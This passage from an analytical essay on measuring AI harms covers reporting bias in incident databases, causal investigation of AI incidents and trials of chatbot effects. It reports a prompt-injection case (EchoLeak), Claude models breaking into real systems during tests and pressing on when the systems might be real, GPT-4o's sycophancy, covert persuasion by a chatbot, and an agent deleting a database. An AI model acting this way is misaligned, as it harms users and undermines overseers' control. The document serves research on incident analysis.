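| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The first two rows come from Waymo's own analysis of its federal crash reports up to June 2026. The third comes from an independent study by an insurer-funded research body, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

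Reporting probability is still a problem here, but mainly for the human drivers. Waymo must report even minor contact, and in 41% of its reported collisions every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. An analyst can check how much the result depends on reporting because researchers have estimated how many crashes go unreported, which no one has done for chatbot incidents.

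The size of the reduction also depends on the comparison used. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. In the independent study, it has the smallest of three, at 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo adjusts its human benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, which may explain part of the gap. The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars operate. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Within those conditions, both analyses found that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, which a list of Waymo crashes alone could not have shown.

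### Whether trends survive a biased count

Incident counts can still show whether a harm is becoming more common, even when they badly understate the total. If a database records 1% of losses every year and its count doubles, losses have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues use this argument to support comparing two periods instead of estimating absolute numbers, provided the method of measurement stays the same.

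News-based databases often fail to meet that condition. The articles in Allaham and colleagues' study, which run up to October 2024, seldom dealt with harms from people's own interactions with AI. Booth reports that records of such harms, including delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025, while records of misinformation and discrimination fell. This may reflect a change in the harms, in what editors find newsworthy, or in both. Lawsuits over suicides made chatbots a major story, and a case that a local paper might have ignored in 2023 could become national news in 2025.

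A trend in incident counts can still be informative when reporting bias changes, if the direction of the change is known. When attention to incidents is growing, the count overstates the growth in harm. So if the count still grows more slowly than use, the harm rate has probably fallen. This conclusion may not hold if attention is actually fading because failures have become routine.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with use for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of misuse, and an index of use from users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about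 80%. The rate still fell when they left out any one source.

If the true rate stayed level, the chance that a failure appeared in these sources must have dropped by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing, and that it outweighs the effect of greater media attention. An 80% drop seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain a good part of the trend. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering smaller failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

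The size of the fall also depends heavily on how the analyst measures use. Incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to business spending on AI, which grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues could compare incidents and use at a single company only once, for OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12% in a year, compared with the fall of about 56% a year implied by the main index. OpenAI may have become better at detecting misuse, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, I trust the direction of the trend more than the 80% figure.

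The bias can shift even when professionals collect the data. Mengesha and colleagues looked at data breaches in finance, using an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. Breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall probably reflects noise and changes in which organisations sent data to Verizon, and they declined to call it a trend.

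They did the same for wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial recognition match. The AI Incident Database recorded six such arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, but a list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union had two in each of those years. If both lists had a stable bias, they should have shown the same trend.

The reply therefore works best for driverless cars, because the law sets what operators must report and analysts can adjust for rule changes when they know the dates. It is weakest for harms that have just become a public concern, which is when officials are most likely to want data on trends.

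### Data that would settle the question

For chatbots, the most useful step would be for every large platform to publish its monthly number of at-risk conversations, separately for adults and teenagers. Outside reviewers could then grade a random sample, using the same criteria each time. A few hundred conversations would easily be enough to distinguish a 60% rate of poor responses from a 33% rate. Finding them is harder, because at a rate of 0.15% of users per week, a reviewer would have to screen about 200,000 users to find 300 who had such a conversation that week. Only the platforms can screen at that scale, and they would have to protect users' privacy.

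Deliberate harms need different data because attackers do not announce their failed attempts. Surveys of the public could provide some of it. Research cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, so there are roughly 20 victims for every complaint. But the surveys behind that figure date from 2005 to 2017, before anyone could cheaply clone a voice. If a government repeated the survey every year and asked about AI, it would learn how many people had been approached (the exposure), how many had lost money (the harm rate) and how many had told anyone (the first part of the reporting probability).

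For rare and serious harms, researchers could use capture-recapture, a method from epidemiology that uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose a news-based database has 40 deaths linked to chatbots, a second list has 50, and 10 deaths are on both. The database contains a fifth of the deaths on the second list, so it probably contains about a fifth of all such deaths, and the total would be about 200.

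This works only if being on one list does not make a death more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair because they draw on many of the same news stories. If 25 of the deaths were on both lists for that reason, the estimate would fall to 80, even though the true number was still 200. Coroners' records would make a better second list if coroners routinely checked whether the person had been talking to a chatbot.

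## Whether an investigation can establish what caused an incident

A coroner who finds chatbot conversations on a dead person's phone has evidence that an AI system was involved. That is enough for a database entry, but it doesn't show that the conversations caused or contributed to the death.

To establish what caused an incident, an investigator needs a specific account of what went wrong and evidence that would look different if the account were false. The usual starting point is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. RadarFirst's *Q3 White paper PART III Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026), a software vendor's guide for companies, recommends starting there. It adds a looser test of "material contribution" for cases where the system did not cause the harm alone but shaped it, sped it up or made it worse. Both tests require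 a claim about what would have happened without the system, and news reports rarely contain evidence for such a claim.

### Turning factors into hypotheses

Aviation investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions and management decisions behind it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI agents and sort the possible causes into three groups:

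- **System factors** are features that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects an AI model to its users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may have more permissions than it needs, or a web page may contain planted text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

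Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

Investigators need different evidence for each group. Documents about how a developer built and changed a system help identify system factors, and information about tools helps identify contextual ones. The main evidence for cognitive errors is in the activity logs, which record each component's inputs and outputs. Logs may also include reasoning traces, the text an AI model writes while working out what to do.

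The paper's worked case is EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices did not explain why Copilot complied. An investigator with access to the records could test explanations such as these:

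| Factor | Hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The input filter failed to recognise the hidden instructions | The filter's log shows that it flagged the email, but another component let it through |
| Contextual | The instructions reached the AI model through the email | The log of the AI model's inputs does not contain the email's text |
| Cognitive | The AI model mistook the instructions for a request from the user | The reasoning trace identifies them as an outsider's, and the AI model complies anyway |

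The last row affects which fix would work. If the AI model could not distinguish an email from a request, its developer could mark outside text more clearly. If it could distinguish them and complied anyway, clearer marking might not help. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information which explanation was correct.

### What public records leave out

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, so they usually lack:

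- the full prompts, and the emails or web pages the system read
- the reasoning traces, and the outputs of filters and other components
- the exact version of the system, its settings and any recent changes to it
- the tools the agent could use, its permissions and any errors the tools returned.

Sidhu and colleagues would add internal company records, such as records of who approved a change and which risks the company had chosen to accept. These could show whether the company missed a fault in a filter or knew about it and accepted it.

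Without this evidence, a causal label has to stay broad. Editors classified a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities as "distributional bias", a mismatch in the data. Ezell and colleagues point out that better records could show whether the developer's instructions had led human raters to reward such remarks. To get more detail, the AI Incident Database began collecting developers' responses to incidents, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but Richards and colleagues report that this has not worked.

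The records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. Automatic monitoring also misses many failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a user takes two months to notice a harm, the log may already have been deleted.

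Hoffmann's six mechanisms show that public records can reveal who did what, including when people failed to catch a system's mistakes. News reports are much less useful for deciding which part of a system to repair.

Language models can suggest causes where a report gives none. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used them to propose possible causes from incident reports. This approach can produce a draft fault tree for each event. Given an article about the hypothetical laptop payment, a language model might propose that the agent followed planted instructions, that a thief had the customer's password, or that the customer approved the payment by accident. All three explanations are consistent with the article, and an investigator would need the logs to determine which is correct.

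These guesses are useful as a list of things to check, but misleading if someone adds them up across hundreds of incidents and treats the totals as findings. The MIT AI Risk Repository's test of eight language models illustrates the risk. On labels for who or what caused a harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose, all eight comfortably exceeded the level of agreement between two human reviewers. But the reviewers worked from the same news reports and were told not to use outside knowledge. The result shows that people and language models interpret the reports similarly, which they would do even if the reports were wrong.

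### OpenAI's flattering update

Having all the records does not guarantee an answer either. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

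OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had changed. In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote responses, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

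OpenAI had tested the changes separately and then evaluated the combined model. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later said was the wrong decision. The user trial was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on users' approval, which the new reward signal also used. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial.

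OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. On 29 April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, according to its announcement as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. By 2 May, it thought each of several changes "may have played a part" when combined. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Restoring the old version was a crude experiment because it removed all the changes at once. Responses became more balanced again, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but this couldn't show which part of the update was responsible. The new instructions on Sunday night also reduced much of the problem, although nobody had blamed the old instructions for it, since a repair can work by changing something other than the cause.

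### Removing one change

To find out more, OpenAI could have trained the model again with one change left out. Its account does not report such a test, and the result could have been hard to interpret. In the following invented figures, the update contains three changes, and 5% of responses are flattering without it:

| Changes included | Flattering responses if all three are needed | Flattering responses if any two are enough |
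|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Any one | 5% | 5% |
| Any two | 5% | 30% |
| All three | 30% | 30% |

Both columns fit what OpenAI saw, because each change looks harmless alone and the full update does not. Suppose the company removes the thumbs-up signal. If all three changes are needed, flattery falls back to 5%, so the signal passes the but-for test, as do the other two changes. Each one accounts for the entire increase of 25 percentage points, so the three contributions add up to 75. No single figure can therefore describe the share of the flattery that the signal caused.

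If any two of the three changes are enough to cause the incident, removing only the signal or only one of the others has no effect. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them contributed. To find the cause, the company would have to remove them in pairs. Three changes make eight combinations and ten make 1,024, and each combination needs its own training run. A developer could start with the changes most likely to interact, such as those that affect the reward signals.

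Rerunning an incident that took place after training takes far fewer resources, because the investigator can keep the same AI model and change only its surroundings. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents a system that reruns failures reported in the news, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database. The system builds an offline copy of the incident and a second copy without the blamed cause, then runs agents in both. It reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 attempts. Agents built on five current AI models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the blamed cause was absent.

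At the lowest of those rates, 18 runs in 100 go wrong, and at most one would have gone wrong anyway, so at least 17 of the 18 failures would not have happened without the blamed cause. This is much stronger evidence than a label based on an article. But it applies to the original event only if the copy resembles it, and a copy based on a news report may leave out whatever the journalist missed. If a thief with a password really took the customer's money, an investigator who tested a convincing replica of the planted text would still blame the text.

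A rerun in which nothing goes wrong is only weak evidence against a suspected cause. An agent that makes a mistake in 18% of runs has an 82% chance of behaving well in one rerun and a 14% chance of behaving well in ten in a row. An investigator who stopped after one or two harmless runs could easily dismiss the true cause.

The same study replicated incidents on five AI models and found that, for all five, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection did. Investigators who look only for planted instructions would miss the causes of incidents that had no attacker.

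### An explanation that changed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' reasoning traces supported this view, since the models repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise.

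A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic no longer thought that operational problems were the whole explanation. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, it found two faults in the models themselves. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that its July report had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

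Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which researchers edited what the model could see at particular points in the record and let it continue. In one case, they added clearer signs that the system was real at a point where a model was about to commit to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with actions outside the test about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. If the model had acted this way because it believed the target was fake, its behaviour should have changed too. The model abandoned its original route only when the researchers added an unmistakable statement that the system was real.

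Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been continuing a pattern already in the record, because the reruns started partway through. The company looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause.

The July explanation was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, so the configuration error passes the but-for test. The models' recklessness probably passes it too, because a more careful model would have stopped. An engineer responsible for test environments and one responsible for training could name different causes and both be right.

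Throughout the revisions, there was no doubt about which systems had acted. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) found the same gap between knowing that a system acted and knowing why across a wider set of cases. In its ratings of the evidence on AI agents' misbehaviour from 2026, it reports high confidence that an AI agent had acted in 13 of the 16 groups of cases it lists, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, a set of controlled experiments on pricing.

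### Whether logs show more than sequence

Supporters of better logging argue that a detailed record can show causation. If the log contains an email with a planted instruction, a reasoning trace that mentions the instruction and a payment that matches it exactly, the explanation seems obvious. In software, an investigator can also follow the same piece of text from one component to the next, which provides more evidence than the order of events alone.

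A sceptic can reply that this shows only the order of events. The agent might have made the payment anyway, and the reasoning trace might be a poor guide to why it did. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that such traces do not always reflect how an AI model reached its output. Anthropic's change of mind illustrates the problem, because the company had complete records of the incidents in July and still concluded too much from them.

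Logs alone cannot establish what caused an incident, but they can rule out some explanations. For example, an email that never reached the AI model cannot have misled it. Investigators also need logs for reruns, because recreating the moment before the mistake requires the exact inputs, version and settings. With the right records, they can rerun an AI agent from that moment many times, which a crash investigator cannot do with a plane in a storm.

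### Deaths linked to chatbots

Rerunning a chatbot can explain why it said something, but not how its words affected the person who read them. In a hypothetical case, someone with severe depression loses a job, spends a month telling a chatbot about wanting to die, and then dies by suicide. On several nights that month, the chatbot had agreed that the situation was hopeless. The illness, unemployment and conversations may all have contributed to the death.

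The logs show what the person disclosed, how the chatbot replied and whether it suggested seeking help. Investigators could use them to disprove a claim that the chatbot had never received a warning, or that it had encouraged the person from the start. They could also replay the conversations to see whether the chatbot usually responds this badly. But they cannot observe what would have happened to the person if the chatbot had replied better.

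The order of events is harder to interpret here than with an AI agent. If the conversations grew darker over the month, the chatbot may have made the person worse, or the illness may have worsened and changed what the person wrote. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so heavy use before a death could be a symptom, a cause or both.

Several contributing causes create the same problem as the three changes to GPT-4o. If removing any one of the illness, the job loss and the chatbot's replies would have prevented the death, all three were but-for causes, and dividing the blame into percentages has no factual basis. If any two were enough to cause the death, the chatbot's replies fail the but-for test even though they contributed. The material contribution test would include them in both cases. But almost any month-long conversation shapes a person's thinking somehow,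 so investigators using that test would need to identify particular replies and explain how they mattered.

They would also have to specify the alternative to what happened, which could be a chatbot that urged the person to call a crisis line, one that ended the conversation, or no chatbot at all. Without a chatbot, the person might have confided in a friend or in nobody. The answer to "Did the chatbot cause the death?" can therefore depend on which alternative the questioner has in mind.

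Evidence about many people would only partly help establish what caused a particular death. Suppose that, among otherwise similar users, three in 10,000 die after conversations in which a chatbot responds badly, and two in 10,000 die after conversations in which it responds well. At least one in three deaths in the first group would then be due to the bad responses, but the figures would not show which ones. The risk after bad responses would have to be more than double the risk after good ones for this calculation to show that a particular death was more likely than not due to the chatbot. Estimates of how often chatbots respond poorly do not provide these death rates, because they do not cover what happens to the users afterwards, and a randomised trial of harmful responses would be unethical.

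An inquest could still find that the person disclosed a plan on a certain date, that the chatbot did not suggest getting help, and that it failed in the same way in most replays. Those findings would justify changing the chatbot even if the coroner could not say whether better replies would have saved the person.

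## Whether a causal model can be tested before the harm occurs

Many pathway models describe harms that have not happened yet, which makes them hard to check. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with decades of flood records, but nobody has records of AI-assisted pandemics. Jackson and colleagues, who reported on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, explain that a model nobody has compared with outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid", but that people build such models to avoid the outcomes that would test them.

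Workshop participants did not resolve whether a causal model can be tested before the harm occurs, but they produced a list of partial checks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model need not predict perfectly, as long as it gives people enough information to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty.

### Partial checks

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a model's result changes when an input changes. The invented payment model multiplied 10,000 pages by 5%, 20% and 50% to get 50 losses. Suppose the company is fairly sure that the agent obeys between 4% and 6% of planted instructions, but knows only that the filter misses between 5% and 60% of payments. Varying the agent's rate gives between 40 and 60 losses, while varying the filter's rate gives between 12.5 and 150. The company should therefore measure the filter's rate first, unless it would make the same decision at 12.5 losses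 as at 150.

A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the total among the factors behind it. Suppose the number of attackers and their success rate both double, and the yearly loss rises from $1 million to $4 million. The extra attackers add $1 million if they are counted before the higher success rate and $2 million if they are counted after it, so their share is the average, $1.5 million. If the factors keep the same order of importance when a modeller repeats the calculation with another expert's estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. But the payment model could pass both checks and still leave out the thief with a stolen password.

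Agreement between separately built models is better evidence, because different teams are likely to make different mistakes. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models and cite weather forecasters, who combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. However, forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day. Models of an AI catastrophe have no such record, so there is no obvious way to weight them.

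Estimates can also agree because they come from the same evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after the forecasters saw one laboratory trial's results and each other's answers. The later forecasts may have been more accurate, but they were no longer independent.

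The other two checks compare a model with real-world evidence. The first tests a single link by experiment. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the model's estimate before adding it to the model, since a result already in the model can't then be used to test it. The second, back-testing, compares the model's estimates with past events and can cover the whole chain. It works only for harms that have occurred often enough, and sources can differ widely on how much damage those harms did. Back-testing is also getting harder for cyberattacks. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will struggle to find attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline.

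### Covert and open persuasion

Experiments on single links have already changed how plausible some pathways look. One feared pathway starts with a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy:

secret instruction → arguments in everyday conversations → users change their minds → votes change

Earlier experiments showed that chatbots can change people's minds, but nearly all paid participants to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

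Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

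The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, and as shifts in support for a hypothetical ballot proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for the proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
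| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert pathway was weak at two steps. First, the argument seldom reached people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention. Second, the argument had little effect on the people it reached. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who received one because of the experiment was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. If the only problem had been that the argument seldom reached people, this figure would have been close to 0.36.

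Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, double the overall figure but well below 0.36. This estimate is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup.

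Applying the 21 points to every user of a secretly instructed chatbot would have overestimated the shift in votes about twentyfold. The open pathway is likely to fail at a different step, because it needs people to start or accept a political conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.51% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

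A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The experiment did not test a chatbot specially trained to persuade, or one that relied on biased sources. But it used an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so covert persuasion could be even weaker in a heated election.

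### Friendly design and loneliness

Researchers have run similar trials on whether chatbots make people lonely. Here the feared pathway is:

friendly or flattering design → attachment to the chatbot → less contact with people → loneliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the first step directly. They altered the internal activity of an open AI model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

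In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, or to use no chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants, about half of the users for 14 days and the rest for one day.

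| Trial | Comparison | What changed | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly versions against cold ones | Sadness when conversations ended rose by 6 points out of 100, and intention to seek AI companionship also rose by 6 | Emotional health, loneliness and social connection |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering chatbot against neutral one | Satisfaction with real social contact was lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | Time spent with other people |
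| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI against one day | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and people met others in person more often | Emotional state and wider well-being |

The first trial confirmed the link from friendly design to attachment but found no sign of the predicted loneliness. The confidence interval for loneliness and social connection together ran from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, so a large average effect within four weeks is unlikely. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly chatbot rather than the friendliest one, so a straight line between the two extremes would have underestimated attachment to the moderately friendly chatbot.

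The second trial suggests a different middle step. People who used the flattering chatbot enjoyed their contact with others less, though they did not see them less often. In a further analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues traced part of this effect to users feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

The third trial suggests a pathway that is missing from the diagram. Participants became less lonely without ChatGPT, even though about 84% of them had mostly used it for productivity, not company. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. If this explains the result, a cold but useful chatbot could also make people lonelier. Kirk and colleagues could not have found this by comparing their versions, because every version was a chatbot. The explanation is tentative because the participants knew which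 group they were in, and because all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample may exclude people who depend on it heavily.

Studies with weaker designs can easily mislead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness. But a simple comparison between two groups of about 90 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the effect Zhao and colleagues found. Their study could detect a smaller effect because it had more participants and measured each of them several times.

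A trial also needs the right comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people get relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. The chatbot had personal information about some of them but not others. Repeated use, not personalisation, was the main reason for changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. Surveying only the personalised group before and after could have led researchers to attribute those changes to personalisation.

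Without random assignment, it is uncertain which factor causes the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But people who already see few friends may be more likely to want an AI companion. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concludes that there is still little evidence of general causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm.

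### From biology questions to a laboratory

Models of misuse depend on uplift, which researchers can measure by comparing people who are given AI with people who are not. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This result did not establish whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work.

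Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners who could only use the internet. The beginners with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the next step. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to learn tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had leading AI models with some of their safeguards switched off. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

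Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. But people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

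The two trials measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a modeller who used 4.16 for a laboratory step instead of 1.42 would get an estimate almost three times as high. One reason for the gap is that laboratory work also takes practice and manual skill. Hong and colleagues report that both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks.

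### From one link to the whole chain

Even when experiments confirm every link in a causal chain, the first event may not lead to the last. Suppose friendly design makes 100 of every 1,000 users attached to a chatbot, and attachment would make 100 of every 1,000 users lonelier. If these are the same 100 people, the design makes all 100 lonelier. If the two groups do not overlap, it makes nobody lonelier. If the overlap is random, it makes about 10 people lonelier. Experiments that test each link separately cannot distinguish these cases.

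Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning the first step and measuring the last. Kirk and colleagues did this when they varied the chatbot's friendliness and measured loneliness, and Velez and colleagues did it for most of the persuasion pathway. Such a trial tests the combined effect of all the links between the two steps, including any the modeller left out. But trials are limited in length, and four weeks may be long enough for someone to become attached to a chatbot but too short for their friendships to fade.

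An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot worsened the health of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations, average health would fall by only 0.002 standard deviations. A trial of 2,000 people would probably include about two such users, or perhaps none if it excluded people in distress. Kirk and colleagues stress that they studied the general population and that reports of mental health crises suggest vulnerable users face greater danger.

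Deaths are even harder to study in a trial. Researchers would need about 390,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from two to three deaths per 10,000 users, and such a trial would be unethical in any case.

Simulation puts nobody at risk but tests less of the causal chain. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of serious harm linked to chatbots. They used an AI model to write 2,160 variations with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, then ran the conversations on four AI models. Another AI model judged that about 37% of the replies it rated made harm more likely. This is a good way to turn incident reports into tests of what chatbots say, but it provides no evidence about how those replies affect people. The judging model also saw each exchange without the earlier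 conversation.

A strong effect at one step can also weaken at later steps. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made success five times as likely. Given this result, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. Their estimate is not a measurement, but it is reasonable because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

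Finding that a link in a causal model does not hold can be more informative than confirming one. If every route to a harm passes through one step, and a good trial shows that AI barely affects that step, AI can add little to the harm by those routes. This conclusion holds only if the trial was large enough to detect an effect, the modeller included every route, and the AI has not changed since the trial.

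The last condition has already failed in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants generally struggled with the hacking challenges even with AI, and the improvement from using it was not statistically significant. Five months after the trial ended, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The earlier trial measured how well people could use AI as an assistant. An agent that does most of the work itself creates a different pathway, in which the user's skill matters much less.

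### A back-test against the attacks of 2026

Cyberattacks are common enough for a rough back-test of SaferAI's nine risk models, published in December 2025. Most of the models imply that cyberattacks should do more damage as AI improves, so a back-test can check whether damage has risen.

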